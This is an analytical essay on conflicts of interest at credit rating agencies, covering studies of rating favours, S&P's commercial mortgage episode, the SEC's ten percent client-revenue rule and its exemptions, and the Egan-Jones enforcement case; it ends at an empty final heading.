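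Even an exact payment is only a guide to the future profit an agency could lose if a client left. A company that paid little last year may be about to commission something large. If agencies favoured such companies in advance, Baghai and Becker's estimates would be too low. The disclosure rule may also have lowered the estimates, since an agency that has to publish its clients' consulting payments has reason to be careful about their ratings.

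The bank study covers the three big agencies in their main markets over a longer period, including a boom and a crisis. But it depends on a model of default risk that Correa had good reason to question. Baghai and Becker had data on actual defaults, but the difference they found in ratings was small and came from six years in one country. Their work supports the claim that an agency treats a paying client better than rival agencies do. It does not show that the client has to be large, because the median payment was worth less than $10,000 and losing it would hardly have affected CRISIL.

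### Separate companies with the same owner

Indian agencies replied that they already had firewalls between their rating and non-rating businesses, Business Standard reported. But the difference in ratings arose even though these firewalls were in place during the years that Baghai and Becker studied, when the agencies provided non-rating services through specialised subsidiaries.

SEBI later required agencies to move most of their non-rating work into a separate legal entity. In September 2018 it gave them two years to do so, according to a SEBI memorandum on the legal website TaxGuru. CRISIL said in *Alignment of ratings activities in compliance with SEBI regulations* (2020) that it would transfer its ratings business to a wholly owned subsidiary. That puts the analysts and consultants in different companies, but the parent still profits from both and loses money if a consulting client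 leaves.

SEBI deleted the clause about separation in January 2026, in a notification that TaxGuru (2026) reprinted. SEBI's memorandum had explained that the clause was redundant because the deadline had passed. The regulations still bar agencies from any work besides rating unless SEBI allows it, so the deletion did not let them bring consulting back.

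## Corporate bonds and commercial mortgages, with many clients and with few

If rating agencies yield to pressure because a few clients supply most of their work, they should yield less where they have many clients. The US corporate bond market has thousands of issuers, and few pay enough in fees to matter much to Moody's or S&P. Securities backed by commercial mortgages (loans on offices, shops, hotels and apartment buildings) come mostly from a small group of investment banks. The best-known study of corporate bonds largely cleared the agencies of favoring clients, whereas S&P's ratings became more generous than its rivals' after it lost its business in one part of the commercial mortgage market. However, the two markets also differ in ways other than the number of clients.

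### Did downgrades come late?

A rating agency can help a company by delaying a downgrade. Until the downgrade, the company can borrow more cheaply, and funds that hold only investment-grade bonds don't have to sell. But investors follow the company too, so the price of its bonds may start to fall before the agency acts, and the longer the agency waits, the more of the fall happens before the downgrade.

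Covitz and Harrison (2004), in *Testing Conflicts of Interest at Bond Rating Agencies with Market Anticipation*, used this pattern to look for favours. They matched about 2,000 rating changes by Moody's and S&P with the prices of the issuers' bonds. Suppose a company's yield spread widens by 100 basis points around a downgrade. The agency told investors a good deal they didn't know if 40 of those points came before the announcement, but very little if 90 did.

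Covitz and Harrison tested two explanations with opposite implications for important clients. If an agency mainly protects its fees, it will wait longest to downgrade the companies that bring it the most business, so investors will have anticipated more of the bad news before the downgrade. Concern for its reputation would instead make it act fastest where a late downgrade would embarrass it most, which often means the same large companies. They found strong evidence for the reputation explanation and no sign that conflicts of interest had an important influence on rating changes.

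More analysts follow large companies, so the prices of their bonds may react early whatever the agency does. That would make agencies look slow to downgrade big clients, so a finding that they are not slow is more convincing. But a study of rating changes misses downgrades that never happened and first ratings that were too high and stayed there. It can also count a late downgrade as prompt if the agency knew of trouble before investors did. This could easily happen, because *Is There a Relationship Benefit in Credit Ratings?* (2011) notes that a US rule limiting what companies could tell investors privately did not apply to the recognised rating agencies. The data also predate the boom of 2004 to 2006.

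Herpfer and Maturana later found the kind of delay that Covitz and Harrison had looked for. Agencies were slower and less likely to downgrade a company when a downgrade would raise its borrowing costs, and this ratings inflation was greatest for the agencies' most profitable clients. Herpfer and Maturana rule out several innocent explanations, including that the borrowers had reduced their debts or hidden information.

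Both studies can be right. An agency may decide most downgrades out of concern for its reputation but still hesitate over the few that would cost a valued client money. If so, having many clients does not stop an agency from favouring the ones it most wants to keep.

### How banks choose a rater

The commercial mortgage deals that caused S&P's trouble were "fusion" deals, which combine many small loans with a few large ones. *In the Matter of Barbara Duka* (2017), a decision by an SEC administrative judge, describes how a bank picks its rating agencies. The bank sends a proposed pool of loans to several agencies, which have about two weeks to examine a sample and say how much protection against losses they would require for the AAA tranche. The bank then usually hires two of them, at least one from the big three. One investor testified that once a bank had a rating from S&P or Moody's, it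 asked a second agency to match that rating and hired the agency only if it could.

Chu (2013), in *Empirical Analysis of Credit Ratings Inflation as a Game of Incomplete Information*, compares this process to an auction in which each agency's bid is its standard for a AAA. An agency can win by offering a looser standard than it thinks is right, which adds to the bias that rating shopping creates even when agencies are honest.

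S&P was strict at first. In June 2009 it published criteria that called for a 19% cushion under the AAA tranche of a standard pool, and the industry thought them excessive. In 2010 it lost a JP Morgan deal partly because of these criteria, and a Deutsche Bank deal because its preliminary opinion was more conservative than those of Moody's and Fitch.

S&P was also losing work because it wanted issuers to take responsibility for the accuracy of the information they gave it. Over four or five months in 2010, it lost at least seven ratings because issuers objected to its terms. By December, all but one of the issuers had agreed to sign. S&P could evidently win a dispute with its clients, at least over contract terms rather than grades.

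### A looser method that investors didn't know about

In late 2010 S&P changed how it tested whether a property's income would cover the payments on its loan. It had been assuming yearly payments of at least a set percentage of the loan, such as 8.25% for an office building, even when the actual payments were lower. It then began using the average of the assumed and actual payments.

A hypothetical $10 million office loan has actual payments of 6.75% a year, or $675,000, and S&P expects the building to earn $800,000 a year. That income falls short of the $825,000 in payments that the old method assumes, but covers the $750,000 that the new one assumes. S&P's model counted a loan as a default only if it failed this income test and the property was also worth too little compared with the debt, but a pool in which more loans pass the income test needs a smaller cushion against losses.

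S&P did not properly disclose the change in its reports on eight deals in 2011. In seven of them, it reduced the required protection by 4.4 to 7.5 percentage points of the deal's value, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of Barbara Duka* (2018). That was a cut of 25% to 55%.

Whether S&P made the change to win business is disputed. The SEC's enforcement staff accused Barbara Duka, who ran the group that rated new deals, of loosening the method for that purpose. After a nine-day hearing, the judge found no evidence of a commercial motive. S&P's analysts had come to think the old method unreasonable, because most of the loans had fixed interest rates and their payments would not rise in a downturn. A Supreme Court ruling in another case then entitled Duka to a new hearing, but she gave it up in a 2018 settlement, paying $7,500 over negligent disclosure without admitting or denying the findings.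 S&P knew that its strictness had lost it deals, but judging by the hearing, its analysts also had an honest reason to change the method.

### The withdrawal of July 2011

On 12 July 2011, S&P published preliminary ratings for a $1.5 billion deal from Goldman Sachs and Citigroup, with a cushion of only 14.5% under the AAA tranche. Investors complained, and one asked how S&P could rate more than 96% of the deal BBB or better. S&P's managers discovered that the published report gave figures from the old method, while the ratings came from the new one. On 28 July they withdrew the ratings, which held up the deal for weeks and angered both issuers and investors. The analysts who had rated the deal all objected to the withdrawal. Another agency, Morningstar, had calculated the same cushions, which gave the analysts some support.

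No bank hired S&P to rate a fusion deal for more than a year, though S&P kept its share of other commercial mortgage deals. The episode shows how easily banks could do without one of the three big agencies. It is less clear whether S&P had offended the banks or investors more, because a bank has reason to avoid both an agency that might pull its ratings at the last minute and one that investors distrust.

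### A study that became a "sales pitch"

S&P tried to return in 2012 with new criteria that called for a AAA cushion of about 20%, nominally slightly larger than in 2009. To support the figure, it published a study that put average losses on commercial mortgages at about 20% in conditions like those of the Great Depression.

The SEC's *In the Matter of Standard & Poor's Ratings Services* (2015) describes how S&P arrived at that number. The senior employee who did the research first calculated losses above 50%, then settled on about 29.5% and asked in his notes how to reconcile this with the 20% benchmark. After discussions with the group that would rate the new deals, he left out defaulted loans that had taken more than three years to resolve, which removed many of the worst losses. The published article also included loans from as early as 1900, many of which the Depression had not affected.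 He told a confidant that the article had become a "sales pitch".

The new criteria were also looser in practice than S&P had announced. When S&P tried them on eight deals with the typical features it had described, the AAA cushion averaged 18.8% and was only 14.8% in one deal. But the criteria did not always favour issuers. Inside Mortgage Finance's *Revised Rating Criteria Would Lower Credit Enhancement for Some CMBS Deals* reported that S&P expected no effect on three-quarters of commercial mortgage deals, and expected upgrades for some securities in the rest and downgrades for others.

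JP Morgan hired S&P for a fusion deal that closed in October 2012. It also hired three other agencies, which some investors took as an attempt to calm doubts about S&P.

### How much more generous S&P became

Baghai and Becker (2020), in *Reputations and credit ratings*, found that after S&P lost the business, it eased its standards relative to other agencies and then won part of the business back. The details below come from a 2016 draft, *Reputation and Competition in the Credit Ratings Market*, which covers 153 fusion deals from 2008 to 2014, of which S&P rated 32.

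They compared S&P's grade for each tranche with those from Moody's and Fitch. This holds the loans and the cushion constant, much as the Indian study compared different agencies' ratings of the same company. Before July 2011, S&P's grades had matched theirs on every tranche of every fusion deal it rated with either agency. The table shows how much more generous S&P became afterwards.

| Fusion tranches compared | S&P's rating relative to Moody's and Fitch | Standard error |
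|---|---|---|
| All | 0.09 notches better | 0.03 |
| Without those that every agency rated AAA | 0.23 notches better | 0.07 |
| From issuers with an above-median market share | 0.14 notches better | 0.03 |
| From issuers with a below-median market share | 0.03 notches better | 0.07 |

A difference of 0.23 notches is equivalent to S&P giving an extra notch to nearly one in four of the tranches that were not rated AAA by every agency. S&P did not become more generous in other kinds of commercial mortgage deals, where it had kept its business, so a general change in its view of commercial property is an unlikely explanation.

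The last two rows do not clearly show that S&P favoured its more important clients, although Baghai and Becker read them as direct evidence that it did. The difference is significant for larger issuers and not for smaller ones, but the gap between the two estimates is 0.11 notches, with a standard error of about 0.07 if the two groups are independent, so it could easily be due to chance. The abstract of the published article does not mention issuer size.

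The measure can also miss leniency. S&P used its undisclosed looser method in early 2011, yet its grades on fusion deals matched those of its rivals. The change may only have brought S&P into line with them. Or the banks may have adjusted the size of each tranche until both agencies would agree on its grade, in which case the published grades would match even if one agency was more lenient.

The ratings also don't show which agencies were right. None of the fusion deals from after July 2011 had defaulted when Baghai and Becker wrote the draft, so Moody's and Fitch may have been too strict. Rating shopping could also explain part of the difference, if banks hired S&P only for deals it happened to be more optimistic about.

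S&P became more generous but recovered only part of its lost market share. During the freeze-out, its share of fusion deals was 70 percentage points lower relative to its rivals than before July 2011. After the new criteria, it was still 43 points lower. Baghai and Becker acknowledge that S&P may have won deals back in other ways, such as by charging less.

### The sanctions of 2015

In January 2015 S&P agreed to pay more than $58 million to settle three SEC cases, two of them about fusion deals, and another $19 million to New York and Massachusetts. It also agreed not to rate fusion deals for a year. It admitted some facts about its 2011 ratings but neither admitted nor denied the findings about the Depression study. The SEC's enforcement director, Andrew Ceresney, said S&P had loosened its criteria "to obtain business" (SEC, 2015).

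S&P lost little business from the ban because its market share had already fallen to a tenth of its 2007 level, according to GlobalCapital's *The SEC banned who from rating what?* GlobalCapital's *Rating agencies approach a crossroad in CMBS* reported that during the ban more issuers chose not to have agencies they saw as conservative rate the riskier tranches. In the first eight months of 2015, Moody's did not rate any deal below the AA class. Investors demanded higher yields on such deals, but the practice continued.

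### Few clients, or clients with somewhere else to go?

Ratings of corporate bonds have been much more reliable than ratings of structured securities. Treasury & Risk's *Big Spenders Rank Higher* (2011) described a study of 30 years of Moody's data, in which 1.8% of A-rated corporate bonds defaulted, compared with 27.2% of A-rated structured securities. The collapse in house prices accounts for much of that gap, and the number of clients is one of several possible reasons for the rest.

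A boom can't fully explain why S&P became more generous, because it did so while the commercial mortgage market was still recovering, with 141 deals in 2014 compared with about 200 a year from 2005 to 2007. Booms may still make ratings more generous. Chu and Rysman (2019) estimate that agencies' incentives to favour issuers substantially distorted ratings in this market, but less so after the crisis.

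Complexity does not explain the timing either, since fusion deals did not suddenly become harder to understand in July 2011. It may help explain why company ratings are generally better. Fong, Hong and colleagues (2022) found that ratings of companies became more optimistic when fewer stock analysts covered them, presumably because an agency is easier to contradict when others publish their own research. Stock analysts do not cover pools of mortgages. But buyers of fusion deals did check the largest loans themselves, and their complaints exposed S&P's change of method.

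Competition between the agencies fits the evidence at least as well as the number of clients does. Becker and Milbourn (2009) studied company ratings as Fitch grew into a serious rival to Moody's and S&P. The two older agencies' ratings rose, and bond yields became less closely related to ratings, even though the agencies still had many clients. Dimitrov, Palia and Tang found that after the Dodd-Frank Act, the US financial reform of 2010, agencies gave companies lower ratings, apparently to protect their reputations, and did so more in industries where Fitch had a small share. Those ratings were not more accurate and produced more false warnings.

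Companies that issue bonds also have less choice of agency. *Is There a Relationship Benefit in Credit Ratings?* describes a "two-rating norm", under which a company needs ratings from both Moody's and S&P to reach most investors. Almost all large US bonds issued from 2002 to 2006 had both. In *Tiebreaker*, Bongaerts, Cremers and Goetzmann (2009) found that companies sought additional ratings mainly for regulatory purposes, and found no support for the idea that they shopped for better grades. A company that needs both agencies has little power over either, however much it pays them. A bank with a fusion deal needs only one of the big three, and by the mid-2010s it had seven or eight agencies to choose from.

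The number of clients probably matters most when those clients can easily switch to another agency. A few banks could shut S&P out of the fusion market because Moody's and Fitch were available, and they could do it quickly because so few banks had to make the same decision. To separate the effect of client numbers from that of available alternatives, researchers would need a case in which the number of issuers changed but the number of acceptable agencies did not, such as a merger between two large arrangers. Neither Covitz and Harrison nor Baghai and Becker had such a case.

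## The US ban on rating a client who brings a tenth of revenue

The United States regulates client concentration with a rule based only on the share of an agency's revenue that one client supplies. The SEC adopted it in June 2007 under a 2006 law meant to increase competition among rating agencies and make them more accountable. The rule applies to agencies registered with the SEC, known as NRSROs.

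### What counts towards the tenth

An NRSRO may not issue or maintain a rating requested by a client that supplied 10% or more of the agency's net revenue in its last fiscal year, according to the Code of Federal Regulations (2021). Because the ban covers maintaining a rating, an agency over the limit must drop the client's existing ratings as well as refuse new ones. The rule does not cover ratings that nobody requested.

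Net revenue includes everything the client paid the agency for any product or service, minus rebates, but not payments to sister companies outside the rating business. The SEC explained in the Federal Register (2007) that this exclusion raises the threshold for agencies with such affiliates, but it can also have the opposite effect.

Suppose an agency earns $100 million a year and its sister company earns another $100 million from consulting. A client that pays $8 million for ratings and $14 million for consulting supplies 11% of the group's revenue but only 8% of the agency's, so the agency may rate it. A client that pays $12 million for ratings alone supplies 6% of the group's revenue but 12% of the agency's, so the agency may not rate it. The first client is the more worrying of the two, because consulting clients in India got better ratings.

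Each NRSRO must also send the SEC a yearly list of its 20 largest issuers and subscribers, with the revenue from each. It must add any other rated borrower or underwriter that brought in at least as much revenue as the twentieth client on the list. The NRSRO can ask the SEC to keep the list confidential. Economists could use these lists to calculate a client's share of revenue directly, instead of estimating it from the volume of securities the client sold.

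### Why the SEC did not settle for disclosure

The SEC allows most conflicts of interest, including payment by issuers, if the agency discloses them and has written procedures for managing them. In 2007 it banned four outright: rating a client that provides a tenth or more of the agency's revenue, rating an affiliate, rating a company whose securities the agency or its analysts own, and using analysts who are officers or directors of the rated company. It reasoned that an agency that charges issuers for ratings cannot avoid the conflict this creates, but can do business without the other four. It also reasoned that so large a client could exercise "substantial influence", and that an agency would find it hard to stay impartial when it stood to lose that much revenue.

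S&P, Fitch and several others replied that agencies could manage this conflict too. Two smaller agencies, LACE Financial and Japan's R&I, warned that a bank sponsoring many structured deals might reach the limit. The SEC answered that 10% was a "very high" threshold, because a single issuer typically supplied less than 1% of an agency's revenue. It promised to watch how the rule affected structured products and to consider exemptions.

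The 1% figure came from a 2003 SEC report, before the mortgage boom peaked. It shows that the cap would rarely restrict a large agency, but not that clients below the cap are harmless. The SEC gave no evidence about the share of revenue at which a client starts to influence ratings. In the break-even example, that share fell from 6.7% to 2.7% as the chance of exposure fell from 5% to 2%, so a cap fixed at 10% protects investors least in a boom, when exposure is less likely.

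A simple cap has the great advantage of being easy to enforce. The SEC needs only the agency's accounts to check the ten percent rule, provided they are accurate. The same set of rules also forbids an agency to offer, in return for business, a better rating than its own procedures would produce. To enforce that ban, the SEC has to show why analysts chose a particular grade, which is difficult even with their emails.

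### How LACE hid half of its largest client

LACE, which had warned about large sponsors, was the first agency to need an exemption. It was a small Maryland firm with revenue of $918,714 in 2008, mostly from subscribers to its bank ratings. Its largest client, which the SEC called Firm A, managed collateralized debt obligations built largely from securities that banks had issued. Firm A paid LACE to rate these pools and report on them to investors twice a year.

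When LACE applied to become an NRSRO in October 2007, it told the SEC that Firm A supplied 18.6% of its revenue. In January 2008 it lowered the figure to 14.2%. The following month the SEC's *Order Granting Temporary Exemption of LACE Financial Corp* (2008) let LACE keep the client until the end of the year. LACE had to disclose that it had a client above 10%, but not the client's name or exact share.

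The SEC gave several reasons for exempting LACE. LACE was small, so one client could easily exceed the limit, and it expected Firm A's share of its revenue to fall. LACE had earned the money from Firm A before applying for registration, and had little time to adjust to the new rule. Having another registered agency might also increase competition. The SEC added that any fixed threshold is a "bright line", and that a client above it does not always create the danger the rule is meant to prevent.

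Firm A's true share of LACE's 2007 revenue was about 28%, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of LACE Financial Corp. and Barron Putnam* (2010). LACE finished $115,450 of work for Firm A in December 2007 but waited until January to send the bill, to keep the client's 2007 share as close to 10% as possible. Accounting rules required LACE to count the money when it earned it. The delay also undermined one of the SEC's reasons for leniency, since LACE had done about half of the year's work for Firm A after applying for registration.

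LACE's auditor asked about the January bill, and the agency's president, Damyon Mouzon, replied that the work had run into the new year. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Damyon Mouzon* (2010), Mouzon told SEC staff about the delayed billing in January 2009, shortly before he left the firm, which had dismissed him. By then LACE had moved another $127,500 of Firm A's fees from 2008 into 2009.

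LACE also treated the roughly 220 banks in Firm A's pools differently from the thousands of others it rated. After analysts finished their usual checks, Mouzon reviewed these banks' ratings again. In each of three quarters that the SEC examined, he changed more than 50 of them, and about 85% of the changes were upgrades. As a result, two of Firm A's six pools got better overall ratings, and in June 2008 one of them rose two notches, from BBB+ to A.

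This is unusually direct evidence that an agency gave a client special treatment, because it includes the ratings from before and after the extra review. That third review could have corrected honest mistakes, but if LACE's model rated banks too low in general, the other banks deserved the same correction. The SEC faulted LACE for failing to disclose the review. It did not find that Firm A had asked for the upgrades or that the new ratings were wrong.

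LACE and its founder, Barron Putnam, settled in September 2010 without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC censured the agency and fined it $20,000, about what it had earned from Firm A each month in 2007. Mouzon also settled without admitting or denying the findings.

### Why small agencies kept asking for exemptions

Realpoint, another small agency, had received a similar exemption in June 2008. It expected its largest client's share of revenue to fall to about 7.5% that year, according to the SEC's *Order Granting Temporary Exemption of Realpoint LLC* (2008). Both agencies changed owners in 2010. LACE became Kroll Bond Rating Agency, and Realpoint became Morningstar Credit Ratings.

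The new owners wanted to charge issuers for rating commercial mortgage securities instead of relying on subscribers. The SEC's *Order Granting Temporary Exemption of Kroll Bond Rating Agency, Inc* (2011) records Kroll's argument that a single such job might bring in over 10% of its revenue. This had already happened at Morningstar, according to the SEC's *Order Granting Temporary Exemption of Morningstar Credit Ratings, LLC* (2012).

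The arithmetic supports them. At the 0.04% fee used in an earlier example, a $1 billion deal brings in $400,000. That would be 30% of revenue for an agency that otherwise earned as much as LACE did in 2008, but only 0.02% for an agency with revenue of $2 billion. An agency that took the job would need total revenue of more than $4 million to stay under the cap. It would also need at least 11 clients, because ten clients of equal size would each supply exactly 10%.

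A strict cap protects the large agencies from new rivals, because an agency can take on large clients only once it has many clients, which is hard in a market with few issuers. The SEC gave two new agencies temporary exemptions and later extended each exemption twice.

| Agency | Exemption granted | Ended at the start of | Most that one client could supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| LACE | February 2008 | 2009 | No limit |
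| Realpoint | June 2008 | 2009 | No limit |
| Kroll | September 2011 | 2013 | No limit |
| Morningstar | March 2012 | 2013 | 25% |
| Kroll | December 2013 | 2015 | 25% |
| Morningstar | December 2013 | 2015 | 20% |
| Kroll | October 2015 | 2017 | 19.5% |
| Morningstar | December 2015 | 2017 | 13% for 2015, 12% for 2016 |

The SEC's *Order Granting Temporary Exemption of Kroll Bond Rating Agency, Inc* (2013) set stricter conditions. Kroll's compliance officer had to check a sample of the ratings it gave to clients that brought in more than 10% of its revenue for signs of commercial influence. Its chief executive had to certify every quarter that the agency had followed its procedures for those clients. Morningstar accepted similar terms in the SEC's *Order Granting Temporary Exemption of Morningstar Credit Ratings, LLC* (2013).

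SEC commissioner Luis Aguilar objected to the extensions in *Statement on the Commission´s Issuance of Certain Exemptive Orders* (Aguilar, 2014) because each agency, counting its predecessor, was now on its third exemption. He said such relief should not continue "in perpetuity" and asked both agencies to explain how they would come into compliance. He also expected lower ceilings if they needed more time.

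The SEC lowered the ceilings in its *Order Granting Temporary, Limited, and Conditional Exemption of Kroll Bond Rating Agency* (2015) and *Order Granting Temporary, Limited, and Conditional Exemption of Morningstar Credit Ratings, LLC* (2015). But the timing suggests that the ceilings partly followed what the agencies were already earning. The SEC set Morningstar's 13% limit for 2015 on December 24, 2015, and the 2013 limits on December 31, 2013. Both agencies' earlier exemptions had expired at the start of those years, and in its orders the SEC did not explain the gaps.

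The SEC's *NRSRO Orders and Notices*, which its staff last reviewed in January 2026, lists no later exemption from the rule. Kroll has stayed registered without one, which suggests that its largest clients fell below 10%. Morningstar's rating business became part of another agency, DBRS, in 2019. When Egan-Jones asked for an exemption, the SEC (2026) refused, partly because Kroll and Morningstar had faced a market with few issuers and Egan-Jones did not.

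Temporary exemptions with falling ceilings were a reasonable compromise if the alternative was to leave the business to three large agencies. The SEC's belief that more competition would improve ratings is harder to defend, since company ratings became less informative as Fitch grew. The exemptions gave banks more agencies to choose from, which may have made it easier for banks to pressure the larger ones, even if Kroll and Morningstar never favoured a client.

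### Would the cap have stopped favours in the mortgage boom?

The rule came too late for the boom of 2004 to 2006, but it would probably have made no difference to the big agencies anyway. At the peak, Moody's drew 44% of its revenue from structured finance. Countrywide and General Motors each sold about 10% of mortgage deals. If fees followed the number of deals, an issuer of that size would have supplied at most:

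10% × 44% = 4.4% of Moody's revenue

The true share was probably lower, because much of structured finance did not involve mortgages. An issuer would have needed about 23% of Moody's structured finance business to reach the cap through that business alone.

An issuer could also have paid Moody's to rate its corporate bonds. Corporate bond ratings supplied 32% of Moody's revenue, so to raise its share of total revenue from 4.4% to 10% this way, the issuer would have had to pay more than a sixth of all corporate bond fees, in a market with thousands of issuers.

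For 2006, He, Qian and Strahan estimated higher yields and steeper price falls for an issuer with a 10% market share. If those differences reflect rating favours, the favours went to clients that supplied less than half the share of revenue the rule allows. The small sums that Indian companies paid for consulting also suggest that agencies may favour clients well below the limit.

An agency that specialised in mortgage securities could hardly have complied with a cap low enough to cover Countrywide. A 4% cap would require an agency to have at least 26 clients, even if they all brought in equal revenue, and ten issuers sold more than half of all deals in this market. The SEC would have had to grant many more exemptions or accept that only large, diversified agencies could rate these securities.

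### Dependence that total revenue conceals

A client that supplies little of an agency's revenue can still matter a great deal to one of its managers. Suppose an agency with revenue of $2 billion has a commercial mortgage unit that earns $40 million, and one bank supplies $8 million of that. The bank accounts for 0.4% of the agency's revenue, far below the 10% cap, but 20% of the unit's. If the unit's head expects to lose staff or a bonus when the bank leaves, the agency's revenue from other units does little to reduce the pressure to keep the bank. In 2005, a complaint from one investment bank helped delay S&P's new rating model, although S&P had many other sources of income.

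Applying the cap to each unit would address this, but large agencies would then face the same problem as small ones, because any unit that rated securities from fewer than 11 issuers would automatically break the rule.

The cap also applies to each client separately. By the rough estimate given earlier, the ten largest mortgage issuers together supplied about 26% of Moody's revenue, though none came near 10% alone. They could put pressure on the agency without conspiring, because all of them gained from a model that required less protection against losses.

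In the break-even example, an agency with revenue of $100 million could lawfully have four clients that each supply 9% of it. If each has a 50% chance of leaving for three years when the agency keeps a strict model, its expected loss from the four combined is $54 million in revenue. That is more than five times the expected cost of a false grade, although a looser model would affect many deals and outsiders might be more likely to notice it.

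The rule is based on a client's share of revenue in the last completed fiscal year. If a client supplied 4% of revenue in one year and 30% in the next, the agency could rate it throughout the second year, while the dependence was growing. The ban would begin in the third year, and the agency would have to drop the client even if the client planned to buy much less. The yearly cut-off also gives an agency a reason to move bills from December to January, as LACE did.

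Past revenue also excludes business that an agency only hopes to win, so the cap would not have applied to the issuer that threatened S&P in 2017.

### Thresholds for European agencies and company auditors

The European Union's threshold is lower, at 5% of an agency's annual revenue, but its 2009 regulation lets the agency keep rating a client above that threshold as long as it publishes the client's name. Investors can then judge that client's ratings for themselves, which they could not do with LACE's anonymous disclosure. But the Indian evidence suggests that disclosure may not be enough to prevent favours.

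Company auditors face a similar conflict because the companies they audit pay them. For clients such as listed companies, the international ethics code for accountants sets a threshold of 15% of the audit firm's total fees. If a client exceeds it two years running, the firm must consider having an outside accountant review the audit before the firm signs the second year's opinion. After five years above the threshold, the firm must normally resign. EU law also uses 15%, but over three consecutive years. The client's audit committee must then discuss safeguards with the auditor, and if the fees stay above the limit, the committee can let the firm continue for at most two more years.

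Britain's audit standard is stricter and addresses two of the gaps in the US rule. An audit firm must step down if it expects a listed client to regularly bring in more than 10% of its fees, so the test covers expected fees as well as past ones. If partners share profits only within their own part of the firm, the 10% limit applies to that part. A partner therefore cannot rely on one client for a fifth of that part's income just because the rest of the firm is large.

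The outside review in the international code is an alternative to disclosure or a ban. It would have suited Kroll and Morningstar, which needed time to find more clients. The SEC instead relied on each agency's own compliance officer to check the ratings and on SEC staff to examine the agency once a year.

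## Egan-Jones and its largest clients, 2017–2026

Egan-Jones is a small rating agency that has twice come into conflict with the SEC over the ten percent rule. In June 2022 the SEC found that Egan-Jones had illegally kept rating a client that supplied 13.9% of its revenue, and that its owner, Sean Egan, had helped decide another client's rating after that client threatened to leave. Egan-Jones and Egan settled without admitting or denying the findings. The agency later asked for an exemption from the rule so that it could do more work for an insurance company, and the SEC refused in 2026.

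Egan was the only shareholder of Egan-Jones, its president and the head of the group that set its ratings, and for most of the period he also chaired the board. He therefore had to think about fees as well as vote on ratings, while at a large agency these tasks mostly fall to different people.

### Client A's deadline

Client A hired Egan-Jones on 11 July 2019 to rate a real estate deal, a job that usually took the agency about five days. Twelve days later the agency discovered that the client's account manager had never passed the request to the analysts. On 31 July the client called the delay "beyond ridiculous" in an email. It demanded the rating by 5 p.m. and threatened to cancel the request and stop doing business with Egan-Jones.

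Egan told the account manager that Client A was important and that he was worried about losing it. He then phoned the client, promised the rating that day and said he was replacing the manager.

A ratings committee met by telephone at about 4:30 p.m. The analyst who presented the deal recommended BBB+. Egan and a senior analyst had the only two votes. The senior analyst asked for information she thought essential to an accurate rating. The agency did not have it, so she abstained, which left the proposal without a majority. At 5:13 Client A emailed Egan to ask where the rating was. At 5:17 Egan became chair and another analyst replaced the one who had abstained. At 5:21 Egan and the replacement approved the BBB+.

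The client had previously pressed only for speed, and the delay was the agency's fault. It then complained about the grade, pointing out that Egan-Jones had recently rated a similar deal two notches higher. When the presenting analyst tried to explain, the client replied "Surely you jest", told the analyst to check the agency's models and forwarded the exchange to Egan. The client asked Egan for an update on 6 August and again the next day.

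Egan told the presenting analyst to develop a new rating tool in response to the complaint. On 12 August another committee met, with Egan and a third analyst as its voting members. The presenting analyst again recommended BBB+. Egan and the third analyst relied on the tool and voted for A−, one notch higher. After the agency sent the new rating, a manager at Client A wrote to his team, "Finally got the A- rating".

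The SEC did not decide which grade was right. Client A had sent no new information about the deal, and the analyst who presented it still thought it deserved BBB+. The timing suggests that the client's complaint prompted the upgrade, a conclusion that the evidence from S&P's 2017 dispute could not support. The complaint may still have led the agency to correct a real mistake, since a two-notch gap between similar deals is a fair reason to look again and the new tool may have been better than the old one.

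### Safeguards that nobody enforced

Egan-Jones had written rules against most of this conduct. It kept its business staff and analysts in separate groups and barred analysts from discussing anything but ratings with clients. Egan, as head of the ratings group, broke the second rule when he phoned Client A about the deadline and the account manager. At S&P in 2017, compliance officers screened the commercial staff's messages to analysts. Screening could not have helped at Egan-Jones, because Egan himself feared losing the client and also voted on its rating.

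Under the committee rule, a rating needed a majority of at least two voting members, so a single abstention could block it on a committee of two. In practice, the agency replaced the member who abstained. The presenting analyst could not vote, presumably to prevent analysts from approving their own work. In August, this meant that the person who had recommended BBB+ could not vote on the decision to raise the rating.

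Clients who disputed a rating were supposed to give written reasons, with any relevant documents, for a committee to review. Client A gave none, and Egan-Jones did not ask for any.

The compliance officer learned more than a month later, when Client A already had its upgrade, that committees with different members had considered the rating. The officer told a colleague that changing a committee's members for an appeal was inappropriate without compliance's approval, because people might accuse the agency of "shuffling people around for a higher rating".

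### Client B and the refund

By August 2017, Egan-Jones's own forecasts showed that Client B might supply more than 10% of the agency's revenue for the year. Egan-Jones had written policies on the ten percent rule, but none covered what to do when a client was about to reach the limit. It kept working for Client B, which supplied 13.9% of its revenue that year. The SEC described no threats or disputed ratings in the case.

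In March 2018 Egan-Jones submitted its accounts for 2017. They included a liability of $538,000, labelled "excess revenue refundable", which matched the amount by which Client B's payments exceeded 10% of revenue. If that sum was 3.9% of revenue, the agency earned about:

$538,000 ÷ 0.039 = $13.8 million

Client B's share of that would have been about $1.9 million.

A company may record such a liability only if it will probably have to pay and can reasonably estimate how much. According to the SEC, Egan-Jones had no reasonable basis for expecting anyone to claim the money. Even if the refund had been real, the client should still have fallen under the rule, which covers clients that supply exactly 10% of revenue as well as those that supply more. Egan-Jones recorded a debt to its client rather than billing late, as LACE had done to lower its largest client's share of revenue.

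From January to May 2018 the agency issued at least 39 new ratings for Client B. It stopped issuing new ones on 25 May but maintained its earlier ratings of Client B's securities until at least December. Issuing and maintaining these ratings broke the rule, regardless of their quality. The case is good evidence that the agency was reluctant to give up a large client, but no evidence that it gave that client better ratings than others.

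### What the settlement cost

Egan-Jones paid a $1.7 million penalty and gave up $129,000 in profits, plus about $18,000 in interest. Egan paid $300,000. The total of about $2.1 million was slightly more than Client B's estimated fees for 2017, and it also covered the Client A case and other violations. Since an agency would expect to pay this much only if the SEC caught it, keeping a client of that size might still have been worthwhile, depending on how much of the fees was profit.

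Other terms probably mattered more. Egan-Jones had to bar Egan from taking any part in setting ratings or developing rating methods, and the bar stays in force if someone else buys the agency. Egan could still own and run the company. The agency also had to train its staff and pay an outside consultant to review its conflict-of-interest policies. It could not dismiss the consultant without SEC staff approval.

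Through the 2024 fiscal year, Egan-Jones also had to report any client that supplied, or seemed likely to supply, 8% or more of its revenue. The reports began with the third quarter of each year, so the SEC could see a client approaching the 10% limit while the agency still had time to turn work down. This partly made up for a weakness in the ten percent rule, which covers only completed years.

### An insurer's request at the end of 2025

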